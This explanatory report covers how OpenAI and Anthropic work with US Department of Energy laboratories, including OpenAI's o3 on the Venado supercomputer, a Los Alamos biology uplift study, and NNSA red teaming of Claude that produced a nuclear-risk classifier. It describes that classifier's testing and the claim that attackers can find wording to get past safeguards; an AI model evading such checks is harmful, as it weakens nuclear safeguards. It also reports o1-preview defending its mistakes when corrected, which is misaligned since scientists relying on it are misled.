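# How frontier AI companies work with the US Department of Energy's national laboratories

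## What the national laboratories are and what roles they could play in frontier AI

The US Department of Energy (DOE) is responsible for 17 national laboratories, which research physics, energy, materials, computing and nuclear weapons. Several date from the Manhattan Project, the wartime programme that built the atomic bomb. Since 2024, the companies that build frontier models (the most capable general-purpose AI models of their time) have worked more and more closely with the laboratories. OpenAI has put models on Venado, a supercomputer at Los Alamos. Anthropic has worked with government nuclear specialists on the risk that its models could help someone build a weapon. Several companies have also pledged to help with the Genesis Mission, the federal programme DOE has led since November 2025 to speed up science with AI.

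DOE and the companies tend to call all of these arrangements partnerships, but the term is too broad to be very useful. It covers a laboratory paying to use a finished model, and it would also cover a company training its next model on a laboratory's secure site. Those two arrangements differ greatly in who controls the technology and how hard it is to steal.

### Who owns and runs the laboratories

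The federal government owns the laboratories, but contractors run all of them except the National Energy Technology Laboratory, where federal employees do the work. DOE hires a contractor, usually a university, a non-profit or a company formed for the purpose, to employ the scientists and manage the site. Battelle Energy Alliance, for instance, manages Idaho National Laboratory for DOE's Office of Nuclear Energy. Contractors also do much of the buying. In February 2026 Battelle, which runs Pacific Northwest National Laboratory, issued a notice on DOE's behalf labelled "AI_Data_Center", according to SamSearch (2026), a website that tracks federal tenders. The notice asked suppliers for information to help plan future purchases. So when a company announces a deal with "the national laboratories", the other party may be one contractor, one office of DOE, or the department as a whole.

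The National Nuclear Security Administration (NNSA), which Congress set up in 2000, is a semi-autonomous agency inside DOE. It maintains the country's nuclear warheads, works to stop nuclear weapons and materials from spreading, and supplies reactors to the navy. It also oversees the three weapons laboratories. Los Alamos in New Mexico and Lawrence Livermore in California design the nuclear part of a warhead, and Sandia, with its main site in New Mexico, engineers most of the rest. After the United States stopped explosive nuclear testing in 1992, the laboratories turned to simulation to judge whether ageing warheads would still work. That is the main reason they own some of the fastest supercomputers in the world.

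The scarcest thing the laboratories can offer an AI company is probably nuclear knowledge that they can lawfully use. US law treats information about the design of nuclear weapons as secret from the moment anyone produces it. If a model gives a confident answer about how to shape a warhead component, checking it requires an expert with a security clearance, as well as a room and a computer network where the answer can lawfully be discussed. The weapons laboratories have all of these. They also have the records of more than a thousand nuclear tests, which a company could not recreate even if it hired people with clearances.

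The laboratories also produce data that nobody can collect from the internet. Livermore fires the world's largest laser at pellets of fusion fuel, and Argonne, near Chicago, runs an X-ray source that scientists use to study the structure of materials and proteins. Through the Genesis Mission, DOE plans to connect such facilities and "unique datasets" to supercomputers and AI systems on one platform (U.S. Department of Energy, *The Genesis Mission*, 2025).

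### Running a model and making one

An AI model is a very large file of numbers called weights. To train it, the developer starts with random weights, runs the model on text, measures how badly it predicts what comes next, and adjusts every weight slightly to reduce the error. Repeating this over trillions of words produces a model that can write and reason. Further training rewards the model for solving problems and behaving as the developer wants. Training a frontier model takes tens of thousands of chips or more, working in sync for weeks or months, and the final run comes after many smaller experiments.

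Inference means using the finished model. The weights stay fixed, and the computer applies them to a question to get an answer. Serving millions of users takes enormous computing power, but running a single copy for a few thousand scientists takes only a small part of one supercomputer.

A company can therefore put a frontier model into a laboratory by delivering the file and the software that runs it. The laboratory can disconnect the machine from the internet and ask the model classified questions that the company never sees, which is very useful to a weapons laboratory. But this does very little to move AI development into government hands. The company trained the model elsewhere and keeps its own copies, and by the time the laboratory is using its copy regularly, the company is training the successor, which the laboratory would have to request separately.

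Anyone who steals a model's weights can run the model without having paid to train it, and can remove its safeguards. The guards and isolated networks at Los Alamos protect only the copy held there, not the company's other copies or the partly trained model in a commercial data centre. For the laboratory's security to cover frontier development, the unfinished weights, the chips training them and researchers' access to both would have to be brought inside its security perimeter.

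Chip counts from 2025 give a rough idea of whether a laboratory could train a frontier model on its own machines. In November 2025 the fastest machine at any laboratory, and in the world by the Top500 ranking, was El Capitan at Livermore, with 44,544 AMD processors. Earlier that year xAI, Elon Musk's AI company, said its Colossus data centre in Memphis had about 200,000 NVIDIA chips, roughly four and a half times as many, and most of them were broadly similar in speed for AI work. El Capitan is also used for classified weapons simulation, so an AI developer could not simply have borrowed it. Both the laboratories and the companies have been building since. DOE announced in October 2025 that Argonne would get a machine called Solstice with 100,000 of NVIDIA's newer Blackwell chips, which would have brought a laboratory close to the largest company sites of that year in computing power.

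El Capitan draws about 30 megawatts. OpenAI's planned site in southern Ohio is to open in 2028 with 800 megawatts, roughly 27 times as much, and to reach about 8 gigawatts when construction ends in 2032. Comparing power understates the gap in computing, because newer chips do more with each watt. To train frontier models, a laboratory would need new machines on a scale that DOE has never bought for itself.

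### Four roles, and how to tell them apart

A laboratory can play four roles in working with a frontier AI company: customer, partner, host or leader. A customer uses the company's finished model, whether it pays or gets access free. A partner contributes knowledge, tests or data that change the company's model or its safeguards. A host keeps the training of frontier models, or the weights under development, within its own security. A leader decides what frontier model to build and directs the work, and the company's role becomes closer to a contractor's.

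| Role | Who pays | Who holds the weights | Where training runs | Who sets the goals |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Customer | The laboratory or DOE, or the company if access is free | The company; the laboratory may have a finished copy | At the company's data centres | The company |
| Partner | Often each side bears its own costs | The company | At the company's data centres | The company, with changes that trace back to the laboratory |
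| Host | Either side | The company, but inside the laboratory's security | At the laboratory | The company |
| Leader | Most likely the government | The laboratory or the government | Wherever the laboratory decides | The laboratory |

Payment is the weakest of these tests, because companies give models away to gain a foothold, and either side could pay the other for hosting. The location of the model's weights is better evidence. A finished copy at a laboratory is consistent with the customer role, while an unfinished model there would show hosting. The test for the leader role is whether a laboratory official could order or stop a training run against the company's wishes.

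The partner role is harder to confirm, because companies and laboratories announce cooperation long before it produces results. A memorandum of understanding (MOU) is a written statement of intent to cooperate, not a contract for services, and signing one does not change any model. Red teaming, in which testers deliberately try to get harmful output from a model, counts toward this role only if the company acts on the results. The best evidence is a specific product of the joint work that the company runs on its own service, such as a classifier (an AI system that sorts conversations into concerning and benign ones).

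Some cases are hard to classify. A laboratory might fine-tune a finished model, which means training it a little further on the laboratory's own data. Although the training runs at the laboratory, it makes more sense to call the laboratory a customer, because it is adapting a product to its own needs. A laboratory that builds its own specialised model for, say, fusion physics is leading that project but not frontier AI. A laboratory can also be a customer and a partner of the same company at once.

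### DOE as a landlord

DOE can also be involved in frontier AI without any of its laboratories. It owns large tracts of land, some with the high-capacity power connections that uranium enrichment once needed, and can lease this land to private firms that want to build data centres.

In April 2025 DOE published a list of 16 possible sites and asked industry what it would take to build there. The department hoped construction would start by the end of that year and data centres would be running by the end of 2027, according to BIC Magazine's *Department of Energy announces plan for AI data center*. OpenAI replied on 7 May that it wanted at least 300 acres, low earthquake risk, enough water, road and rail links and skilled labour. Its lobbyist Chan Park also pressed for tax breaks and low-interest loans. In July DOE chose Idaho National Laboratory, the Oak Ridge Reservation in Tennessee, Paducah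 in Kentucky and Savannah River in South Carolina as the first four sites to offer, according to the department's *DOE Announces Site Selection for AI Data Center and Energy Infrastructure Development*.

The terms left the cost and the risk with the developers. For Idaho, DOE expected projects to be viable without direct government funding, although applicants could propose to supply computing or power services, according to a summary by the law firm Holland & Knight (2025). At Oak Ridge, applicants would pay for everything and would build, operate and eventually dismantle the data centres, according to the U.S. Department of Energy's *U.S. Energy Department Seeks Proposals for AI Data Centers, Energy Projects* (2025). Officials' comparison with the Manhattan Project is a poor one, because in the 1940s the government chose the goal, paid the bills and owned the plants.

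DOE offered developers two parcels at Oak Ridge, one of them next to Oak Ridge National Laboratory. Darío Gil, DOE's under secretary for science, described the offer as "more than a ground lease", a chance for companies to anchor a partnership with the laboratories. Developers sent proposals, but *DOE dialing back data-center investment in Oak Ridge*, by Ben Pounds, reported in August 2026 that DOE is turning them down for now and concentrating on leases at Paducah and at Portsmouth, a former enrichment plant in Ohio. A DOE spokesman gave no reason beyond that focus and did not rule out data centres at Oak Ridge later.

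| Site | National laboratory at the site | Developer | Planned size | Status | AI company as tenant |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Portsmouth, Ohio | No | SB Energy (SoftBank) | About 8 GW of computing | First 800 MW due in 2028 | OpenAI |
| Paducah, Kentucky | No | Brookfield, with NextEra for power | 1.8 GW | Completion due in 2031 | None named |
| Savannah River, South Carolina | Yes | Amentum | 1 GW | Lease under negotiation as of July 2026 | None named |
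| Oak Ridge, Tennessee | Yes | None | None set | Proposals turned down for now | None |
| Idaho | Yes | See below | None set | DOE's choice was due on 19 December 2025 | See below |

Idaho is the least clear case. *Federal government to turn Kentucky uranium plant into AI data center*, an Associated Press report on the programme carried by ABC News and dated 30 July 2026, covers projects at Paducah, Portsmouth and Savannah River but mentions none in Idaho.

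Portsmouth has progressed furthest, although it was not among the four sites DOE named in July 2025. In March 2026, DOE announced that SB Energy, a company in the Japanese investment group SoftBank, would develop the site, with $33.3 billion of Japanese money for gas-fired power (U.S. Department of Energy, *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Ensure Affordable Energy*, 2026). In August, OpenAI (2026) announced that it would lease about 8 gigawatts of capacity there for 20 years. (Axios' *OpenAI announces massive data center in Ohio with Nvidia guarantee* (2026) gave the term as ten years, but NVIDIA (2026), which will supply the chips, also gives it as 20.) OpenAI wants the capacity partly for "frontier training", so it may well train its future models on federal land.

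That still does not make DOE a host in the relevant sense. Portsmouth has no national laboratory. SB Energy will build, own and operate the data centre, so OpenAI will rent from SB Energy rather than from DOE. NVIDIA, not the government, has agreed to cover up to $105 billion of losses if OpenAI fails to pay its rent. Neither OpenAI's announcement nor DOE's gives the department responsibility for guarding model weights or a say in what OpenAI trains. DOE suggested in March that the centre "could have dedicated support" for research on fusion, quantum computing and national security, but a share of the computing would make DOE only a user of the centre.

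It is unclear how much of the project will stand on DOE land. OpenAI describes a mixture of private land and cleaned-up federal land. But according to Data Center Frontier's *PORTS-Pike Takes Shape as an 8-GW AI Infrastructure Model* (2026), the federal permitting record shows two data centre buildings on about 1,300 acres of private land next to the DOE site. The first buildings may therefore be outside DOE land.

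The U.S. Department of Energy's *Energy Department Announces Partnership to Expand Reliable, Affordable Energy Access* (2026) puts private investment in the Paducah site at more than $100 billion. The investment firm Brookfield will develop and operate the data centre there. Savannah River differs from the other sites because NNSA itself would be the landlord and a national laboratory shares the site. In July, NNSA (2026) chose the engineering contractor Amentum to negotiate a lease in phases for a data centre with its own gas power and, later, nuclear power. The agency noted that selection for negotiations is not a final award.

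## OpenAI's models on the Venado supercomputer at Los Alamos

OpenAI's work with Los Alamos began with biology. In July 2024 the company announced that it and the laboratory would measure how far a language model could make up for a novice's lack of practice in laboratory work (OpenAI, 2024). A novice who gets a procedure from a model may still fail to carry it out, because bench work depends on skills that people normally learn by practice. The White House had recently issued an executive order directing DOE's laboratories to help evaluate what frontier models can do in biology.

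The plan was for experts and novices to attempt harmless tasks, such as putting foreign genes into bacteria, that resemble steps in more dangerous work. GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, would guide them aloud, using a camera feed of their work.

### What the biology study found

The study the laboratory eventually published was more modest. *Measuring skill-based uplift from AI in a real biological laboratory* (Romero-Severson, Harvey and colleagues, 2025) tested ten Los Alamos employees, all novices. Each had about three days to make *E. coli* bacteria produce proinsulin, which the body turns into insulin, and could try again after failing. Five had only the internet, while the other five also had o1, an OpenAI "reasoning" model, which works through a problem in steps before it answers.

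| Result | Internet only (5 people) | Internet and o1 (5 people) |
|---|---|---|
| Finished on the first attempt | 1 | 3 |
| Finished within two attempts | 3 | 4 |
| Finished, and tests found proinsulin | 2 | 3 |

The o1 group did better on every measure, but the numbers are too small to mean much. If o1 made no difference and the same four people would have finished on their first try in either group, random assignment would still put at least three of them in the o1 group about 26% of the time. Specialists also helped anyone who got stuck, and the task was easy enough that most people managed it without AI, which left little room for o1 to show an effect. Romero-Severson and colleagues concluded only that their results are consistent with AI raising people's practical skills. In July 2025, Los Alamos National Laboratory's *The science behind human-AI interactions in biological research*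 (2025) had presented the findings less cautiously, as showing how AI can raise novices' skills.

The researchers' observations of volunteers may be more useful than the scores. In early trials, volunteers used a version of ChatGPT with video and voice, but they found it distracting and mostly fell back on text. It also repeatedly told them to press a red button that the equipment didn't have. Switching to o1 seemed to solve this, although its long answers slowed people down. The researchers suggested that developers could hinder malicious novices by making models refuse detailed instructions for common laboratory equipment, though such refusals would presumably hinder honest students too.

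Los Alamos paid for the study from its own research budget, while OpenAI supplied the models and technical advice. It is less clear whether OpenAI changed anything as a result. Los Alamos said in January 2025 that its projects with the company had improved AI safety, but gave no example. OpenAI's *Deepening our collaboration with the U.S. Department of Energy* (2025) describes the biology work but gives no example either.

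### The January 2025 agreement

Los Alamos scientists also tested OpenAI's models on problems from their own fields. Almost 20 researchers began testing o1-preview, an early version of o1, in September 2024, the day after its release. Pruet, Duraisamy and colleagues (2024) reported on 16 of these problems in *Implications of new Reasoning Capabilities for Science and Security*, which they did not present as a rigorous study. Most participants judged the model's reasoning to be as good as a master's or doctoral student's. One finished in two days a project on the geometry of colour that would otherwise have taken two weeks. But when another asked the model to design a controller for an unstable system, it made critical errors and kept insisting on wrong solutions. All but one of the participants called access to such models important or essential.

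On 30 January 2025 OpenAI agreed to install o1 or another model in its "o-series" on Venado, with Microsoft's help. Researchers from Los Alamos, Lawrence Livermore and Sandia would share it. OpenAI's *Strengthening America’s AI leadership with the U.S. National Laboratories* (2025) listed disease, energy, cybersecurity and basic physics among the uses. Los Alamos National Laboratory (2025) added that Venado would move to a classified network, a detail OpenAI left out.

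OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, attended the Washington meeting where the company announced the deal to members of Congress and Trump administration representatives. Axios' *OpenAI to provide its models to Los Alamos, other national labs* described the deal as part of OpenAI's effort to work with the new administration.

In one sentence setting out its terms for nuclear work, OpenAI said it would support the laboratories' efforts to reduce the risk of nuclear war and secure nuclear materials and weapons, with "careful and selective review of use cases" and safety advice from OpenAI researchers with security clearances. OpenAI did not specify in that sentence who would review uses or whether it could refuse one. These details matter because OpenAI cannot monitor a classified machine from its own offices the way it can monitor ChatGPT. Any limit on use would have to depend on the contract,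 the laboratory's own rules or cleared OpenAI staff with access to the system.

### Venado and the move to a classified network

Hewlett Packard Enterprise (HPE) and NVIDIA built Venado in 2024. It has 2,560 of NVIDIA's Grace Hopper "superchips", each of which combines an ordinary processor with an AI chip, and 920 superchips with only ordinary processors. In August 2025 it was the world's 19th-fastest supercomputer. It has more than enough AI chips to run a finished model but far too few to train a new frontier one. xAI's Colossus had about 78 times as many in 2025.

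OpenAI delivered the model in May 2025. Its representatives arrived with armed guards and carried the weights in locked metal briefcases, according to Vox's *What happened when they installed ChatGPT on a nuclear supercomputer*, which Joshua Keating wrote after visiting Los Alamos in January 2026. Vox dates Venado's move to the secure network to August 2025, but Los Alamos National Laboratory's *Venado's yearlong voyage powers vital AI science* (2025) suggests that the move started earlier, since in mid-May it described the machine as moving to a classified network.

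On 28 August Los Alamos National Laboratory announced that Venado was running o3 for national security research. NNSA (2025) referred only to "o-series" models in its version of the announcement. The laboratory called o3 OpenAI's latest reasoning model, but OpenAI had released GPT-5 three weeks earlier, so at launch the weapons laboratories had an older model than OpenAI's ordinary customers could use.

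The laboratory said Venado would help scientists study how plutonium ages and make sure safeguards against biological threats work. Staff type questions to the model from their desktop computers. Gary Grider, who directs high-performance computing at Los Alamos, told Vox that demand was overwhelming and that he "was surprised how fast people became dependent on it". Mike Lang, who heads the laboratory's National Security AI Office, hoped AI could help find explosives that are safer to handle and weapon components that are cheaper to make.

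Venado also runs conventional simulations of how warheads behave under stress, and public accounts tend not to distinguish these clearly from the use of o3. Vox, for example, describes the records of past nuclear tests as training data for AI but does not report that anyone has trained o3 on them.

The move set back open science by cutting off several unclassified projects. In March 2025, Jason Pruet, then head of the AI office, had described giving universities access to Venado as part of the laboratory's purpose (Dickman, *Q&A with Jason Pruet*, 2025). Los Alamos plans to make up for the loss with two new supercomputers, Mission for weapons research and Vision for less sensitive science. Vox expected both in summer 2026, but in mid-July NNSA (2026) still described them as machines that HPE would build, using NVIDIA's newer Vera Rubin chips.

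### What is not public

OpenAI brought a copy of the model's weights to Los Alamos, where it runs on a system with no connection to the wider internet. This is the best-established fact about the arrangement, and the terms on which the laboratory holds the copy are much less clear. Neither side's announcements state the price, if any, or whether the laboratory may keep the weights indefinitely, adapt them with its own data or move them to another machine.

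Venado cannot download a new model from OpenAI over the internet, so replacing o3 would take another physical delivery or some other approved transfer. Neither side has said in its announcements who decides when to replace the model, or whether the January 2025 agreement covers later models.

It is therefore hard to tell which OpenAI models Venado runs in 2026. Vox's April report names only o3. In December 2025, OpenAI referred to "advanced reasoning models" on Venado, and the plural may mean that it had added others. Los Alamos National Laboratory's August 2026 fact sheet, *A National AI Initiative to Solve Key Challenges in Security and Science*, credits Venado with advancing work on "reasoning capabilities" but does not name a model. If o3 is still the only OpenAI model there, weapons scientists are relying on a model that OpenAI released to the public in April 2025.

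### The 1,000 Scientist AI Jam

Between the January agreement and the delivery of o3, about 1,500 scientists at nine DOE laboratories, including Los Alamos and Livermore, spent a day using the companies' models. The event, held on 28 February 2025, was called the "1,000 Scientist AI Jam". According to OpenAI's *The First-Ever "Scientist AI Jam Session"*, the scientists put more than 4,000 research questions to its models, including the small reasoning model o3-mini, and wrote more than 20,000 prompts. Their subjects included natural pesticides, power grid security, weather prediction and nuclear forensics (tracing where radioactive material came from).

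Anthropic supplied Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which it had launched that week. The company wanted scientists to try the model at each stage of research, from searching the literature and proposing hypotheses to planning experiments and analysing results.

In return, the companies got feedback from scientists on their models. Working scientists' questions reveal a model's failures better than exam-style tests do, and only an expert can spot a subtle error in an answer about, say, fusion. OpenAI later wrote that participants had evaluated its models' responses and given "structured feedback to inform future system development". Anthropic also expected the event to help it improve Claude. But neither company's account includes the feedback or an example of a change that resulted from it.

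Chris Wright, the energy secretary, spent part of the day at Oak Ridge with Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president. Wright likened AI development to the Manhattan Project and called it "a race that the United States must win". The comparison fits the Jam as poorly as it fits DOE's data centre leases, because government-funded scientists spent the day trying out products that private companies had already designed and trained, and the companies collected their feedback.

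Some of the people running AI at Los Alamos are also wary of this kind of language. A month after the Jam, Pruet agreed that AI could give nations a decisive advantage, but was "increasingly uncomfortable" with treating it as a traditional arms race and thought managing the risks might require new international agreements. Lang told Vox it was a mistake to describe AI as a weapon or its development as an arms race. Lang wanted to copy one part of the Manhattan Project, the way it gave scientists from many fields a common goal.

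### Objections to AI in weapons laboratories

Herbert Lin, a security researcher at Stanford University, says in Scientific American's *Trump's Genesis Mission puts AI to work on nuclear weapons* that nobody is proposing to let AI decide to launch nuclear weapons. That possibility is many people's first worry about AI and nuclear weapons, but Lin regards AI in weapons research as the next step in the field's long history of computing. At Los Alamos, Bob Webster, the deputy director for weapons, similarly told Vox that the laboratory is not building Skynet, the AI that turns on humanity in the *Terminator* films, and the physicist Alex Scheinker described AI as "just more math".

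This is a good reply to the fear of an automated launch, but it does not address the more ordinary risk that scientists will trust wrong answers. Lin also warned that many people treat AI as an oracle, particularly when judging whether an attack is under way. In Los Alamos's own 2024 trial, o1-preview generated defenses of its mistakes when a researcher tried to correct them, which makes Grider's remark about dependence less reassuring. Weapons scientists can check a model's suggestions against decades of test data and experiments, so they would probably catch a single bad answer early. But the laboratory did not explain at the launch how staff should check o3's answers.

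Others are more concerned about oversight. Bahrad Sokhansanj of the Institute for Law and AI, who used to work at Livermore, told Scientific American that faster research could also produce dangerous results, such as a route to a biological weapon, and that DOE should spend some of its AI money on countermeasures and cybersecurity. *Project Genesis at LLNL*, by the Livermore watchdog group Tri-Valley CAREs, argues that the laboratory's combination of classified data, experimental facilities and computing power calls for close public attention. That is difficult because outsiders cannot inspect classified uses of o3. The announcements omit even the commercial terms, which would reveal little about weapons.

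### Which role Los Alamos plays

With Venado, Los Alamos is mainly a customer, using a finished model for its own purposes. In the biology study and the Jam, the laboratories acted partly as partners, since they contributed expertise that could improve OpenAI's models. The public record does not show that this expertise improved them.

With its briefcases, classified network and copy of the weights on a government machine, this arrangement comes closer to hosting than anything else described here. But OpenAI had already released the model to the public, and GPT-5 was out by the August launch, so stealing the Los Alamos copy would not have given a thief OpenAI's newest work.

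Aric Hagberg, who heads the laboratory's computational sciences division, told Vox that for the first time on a really big scale, "we find ourselves not in a leadership role here". Pruet was uneasy about this, and argued in the March 2025 interview that a country cannot let somebody else control its AI, any more than its oil or food. But he also thought working with industry was "the only possible path", because the companies were so far ahead and investing so much.

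Los Alamos would like a larger role, and in the August 2026 fact sheet it proposes using its experimental data, including records of weapons tests, to build "frontier-class AI models for defense and research". It would have the leader role if it chose the design and directed the training. But the fact sheet is a pitch for "sustained investment". It lists a government affairs adviser as the contact and gives no budget, schedule or computing requirement for such a model.

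## Anthropic's nuclear-risk work with NNSA and the 2026 order to stop using Claude

Los Alamos uses OpenAI's models to work on American nuclear weapons. NNSA's project with Anthropic aimed instead to keep the company's model, Claude, from helping anyone else build nuclear weapons, and it led to a safeguard that Anthropic runs on its own service. In February 2026, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's technology because of a dispute between the company and the Pentagon that did not involve the laboratories.

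### Why Anthropic could not test Claude alone

An AI company can test for many dangers by itself. For example, its staff can test whether a model can write malicious software by asking it for some and running the code on an isolated computer. But checking a model's answers about nuclear weapons requires experts with security clearances. These experts generally cannot lawfully tell Anthropic's staff whether Claude's answers are right, since even saying that an answer is wrong reveals information.

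The company also doesn't know which questions to ask. Much of the physics is in textbooks, and it takes knowledge of real weapons programmes to recognise an ordinary-looking question that a bomb-maker would get stuck on. Anthropic says it turned to NNSA in April 2024 because the information is sensitive.

NNSA's specialists red teamed Claude 3 Sonnet and later Claude 3.5 Sonnet, according to Axios' *Anthropic, feds test whether AI will share sensitive nuke info*, published that November. They worked in a top secret environment, and Anthropic believed nobody had used a frontier model in one before. Amazon's cloud business helped prepare Claude for government use, so the secure computers may have been Amazon's rather than a laboratory's. The pilot was to run through February 2025, but testing seems to have lasted longer, since Anthropic says a full year of red teaming came before the work on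 safeguards.

Anthropic did not disclose what NNSA found. That is reasonable, because a list of the weapons questions Claude answers well would be useful to people trying to build a bomb. But without the findings, outsiders cannot tell whether the 2024 models offered such people any real help, or how much risk there was for a safeguard to remove.

### Building the classifier

In August 2025 Anthropic announced that it had developed a classifier with NNSA and unnamed DOE laboratories. NNSA had drawn on its red teaming to list signs that a conversation concerns weapons development rather than nuclear energy, medicine or policy. It wrote the list at a classification level that Anthropic's team was allowed to see, so the company could learn what a worrying conversation looks like, presumably without learning which answers would work in a real weapon.

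Anthropic's staff turned the list into a classifier that works on conversations as they happen. They needed examples to test it, but neither side could offer real ones because NNSA had to protect secrets and Anthropic had to protect its users' privacy. So Anthropic took sample prompts from NNSA and generated more, some concerning and others harmless, for over 300 in all, according to FedScoop's *Anthropic developing a new tool to detect concerning AI talk*.

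Anthropic ran these prompts through the classifier and sent the results to NNSA, which checked them against the labels the prompts should have received. Anthropic then adjusted the classifier, and they repeated the process. Anthropic later turned the classifier on for part of Claude's real traffic, as an "experimental addition" to its other safeguards. It also offered the approach to competitors through the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body.

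### What the test results mean

In preliminary testing the classifier caught 94.8% of the concerning prompts and flagged none of the harmless ones. Overall, 96.2% of its labels were right. Anthropic's announcement does not give the number of prompts of each kind, but these percentages are enough to estimate it. If *p* is the share of prompts that were concerning, then

0.948*p* + (1 − *p*) = 0.962,

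which makes *p* about 0.73. With a total of 300 prompts, the results would have looked roughly like this:

| Prompts | Flagged | Not flagged | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Concerning | 208 | 11 | 219 |
| Harmless | 0 | 81 | 81 |

The classifier raised no false alarms in about 80 artificial harmless conversations, which is encouraging, but the sample is small. If it wrongly flagged a share *q* of harmless conversations, the chance of seeing no errors in 80 would be (1 − *q*)^80, which falls below 5% only when *q* exceeds about 3.7%. The test is therefore compatible, at 95% confidence, with any false-positive rate up to about 3.7%, even if real harmless conversations resemble the artificial ones. Anthropic drew a stronger conclusion, saying the result suggested that the classifier would not flag legitimate educational, medical or research discussions.

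Small error rates matter here because nearly everyone who asks Claude about nuclear topics is harmless. Suppose, for illustration, that 100,000 people ask a harmless nuclear question and 20 ask about building a weapon. A classifier that caught 94.8% of the weapon questions and wrongly flagged 1% of the harmless ones would produce about 19 correct flags and 1,000 false ones, so fewer than one flag in fifty would be correct.

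When events in the Middle East put nuclear weapons in the news, the classifier wrongly flagged some real conversations that were only about those events. Anthropic caught the mistakes with a second tool, which summarises several flagged conversations together for more context. Anthropic acknowledged that the artificial prompts had been clear examples of what should or should not be flagged, while real conversations often fall in between. It still judged that the classifier performed well, but it published no error rates for real traffic.

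The detection rate may also be too high. According to Axios' *Anthropic, DOE team up to spot dangerous nuclear chats*, Anthropic used the artificial prompts both to train the classifier and to test it. If the same prompts served both purposes, the classifier would probably do worse on new ones. The best evidence that it works outside the test is that it flagged deliberately alarming prompts sent to Claude by Anthropic's own red teamers, who didn't know the classifier was on. That was a fair blind test, but Anthropic did not give the number of prompts, and its staff may not write like someone trying to avoid notice.

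### Objections to giving companies nuclear information

The AI Now Institute, a research group critical of the technology industry, thinks AI companies should have no access to nuclear secrets. Its *Fission for Algorithms* (2025), co-written by the safety engineer Heidy Khlaaf, argues that a model can be useful for sensitive nuclear work only if it receives sensitive data, either in training or in users' questions. It says the companies lack the expertise to recognise and protect nuclear secrets. It also warns that a model trained on such data would carry traces of it, which attackers might extract from the model's answers.

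Its examples are Microsoft's work on reactor licensing and OpenAI's deal with the national laboratories, and the argument fits them better than it fits the classifier. NNSA gave Anthropic a list of warning signs rather than weapon designs, and Anthropic didn't have to train Claude on secrets to build the classifier. Still, the list must be somewhat sensitive, because anyone who stole it would know what to avoid saying, and it could be stolen from more places as more companies adopt the approach.

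The AI Now Institute also argues that attackers can always find wording that gets past a model's safeguards. If that is right, the classifier will mostly catch careless people. It could still help against careful ones, because someone looking for such wording is likely to send several suspicious messages first, and Anthropic can review those.

### Claude at Livermore and other laboratories

The concern about sensitive questions matters more when laboratory staff use Claude for their own research. In July 2025 Lawrence Livermore made Claude for Enterprise, the version Anthropic sells to organisations, available to all of its roughly 10,000 staff. This followed a pilot and a March event where, according to Anthropic, about 3,200 employees saw what Claude could do.

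Anthropic's *Lawrence Livermore National Laboratory expands Claude for Enterprise use* (2025) says staff could use Claude to analyse fusion experiments, speed up code for the laboratory's supercomputers, or study data on the spread of radioactive, chemical or biological material after an accident or attack. It also lists nuclear deterrence among the uses. Anthropic suggested that Claude could help teams share knowledge across work "potentially spanning classified and unclassified projects", but did not explain how they would keep the two apart. The security features it mentioned, such as encryption and activity logs, are common in business software and fall far short of the isolated network that holds OpenAI's o3 at Los Alamos.

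Other laboratories used Claude on a smaller scale, or at least with less publicity. Lawrence Berkeley had it by early 2026, according to Axios' *These federal agencies may have a Claude problem now*. FedScoop's *Anthropic faces fallout across federal agencies from DOD clash* reported that Idaho was testing it for coding and other tasks. In December 2025, Anthropic agreed to a broader partnership with DOE and cited the classifier and the Livermore rollout as earlier joint projects.

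### The order and the designation

Two months later Anthropic's relations with the government broke down over military uses of Claude. The Pentagon wanted to be free to use it for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic would not drop its bans on mass surveillance of Americans and on fully autonomous weapons. *Mind the Gap* (Khlaaf, Myers West and Whittaker, 2024) had criticized the debate about AI and national security for focusing on hypothetical help with nuclear, biological and chemical weapons at the expense of AI's present use in surveillance and targeting. The dispute was about the second subject, and came after almost two years of cooperation between Anthropic and the government on the first.

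The government took two separate steps against Anthropic on 27 February 2026. First, Trump ordered every federal agency to "IMMEDIATELY CEASE all use of Anthropic's technology", as Fortune (2026) quoted it. He posted the order on social media about an hour before Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth's deadline for Anthropic to give way. Trump allowed "Agencies like the Department of War" (the administration's name for the Pentagon) six months to phase out Anthropic's products, but did not specify which other agencies this covered.

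Hegseth then designated Anthropic a supply-chain risk. The Pentagon formally notified the company on 5 March, according to Michigan Public's *Pentagon labels AI company Anthropic a supply chain risk* (2026). Hegseth said the designation barred all contractors, suppliers and partners of the US military from doing any business with Anthropic.

The order applied directly to DOE because DOE is a federal agency. The designation came from a department that does not run the laboratories, but it could still affect them because many also do research for the military. On 2 March, *Can your lab still use Claude?* (Buntz, 2026) reported that federally funded laboratories did not know whether using Claude would put their government work at risk. The next day, Berkeley's IT department posted a notice directing staff to current guidance on Claude "in light of recent federal direction", but gave no further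 detail (*Anthropic/Claude Usage Update*, Van Every, 2026).

DOE reacted more slowly than some other departments. The health department told staff it was disabling Claude, and the Treasury moved roughly 100 engineers to rival products, a change its spokesman described to FedScoop as easy. An NNSA spokesperson said only that DOE was "reviewing all existing contracts and uses of Anthropic technology" (Salem 2026, *Trump, Anthropic feud has potential implications for NNSA*).

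Read literally, the order to stop "all use" of Claude covered NNSA's red teaming, which tests whether the model is dangerous. It is not obvious that the order should have covered this work. Stopping the tests would have made little sense as a way to protect national security, because the government's nuclear experts would have lost access to Claude while the public kept it.

### What the courts have decided

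Anthropic challenged the government in two courts, with different results. In San Francisco, Judge Rita Lin issued a preliminary injunction on 26 March that paused the plan to cut ties with the company. She delayed the injunction for seven days so the government could appeal, according to Bloomberg Government's *Anthropic Wins Court Order Pausing Trump Ban on AI Tool* (2026). The Justice Department filed a notice of appeal on 2 April, according to Bloomberg Government's *DOJ to Appeal Court Order Halting Trump’s Ban on Anthropic AI* (2026).

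The injunction still had practical effects. The General Services Administration, which handles much of the government's buying, had removed Anthropic from its purchasing lists in February but now restored the company's earlier position. By 6 April, federal workers who had lost access to Claude were hearing they could log in again, according to Swift (2026), *Federal workers can log back in to Anthropic's Claude following US injunction*.

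In August the San Francisco court ruled for Anthropic again. It rejected the Pentagon's claim that the company has "backdoor access" to Claude once the military has installed it, SiliconANGLE reported. It also found that one supply-chain designation was unconstitutional retaliation for Anthropic's speech, according to *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026), by the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer.

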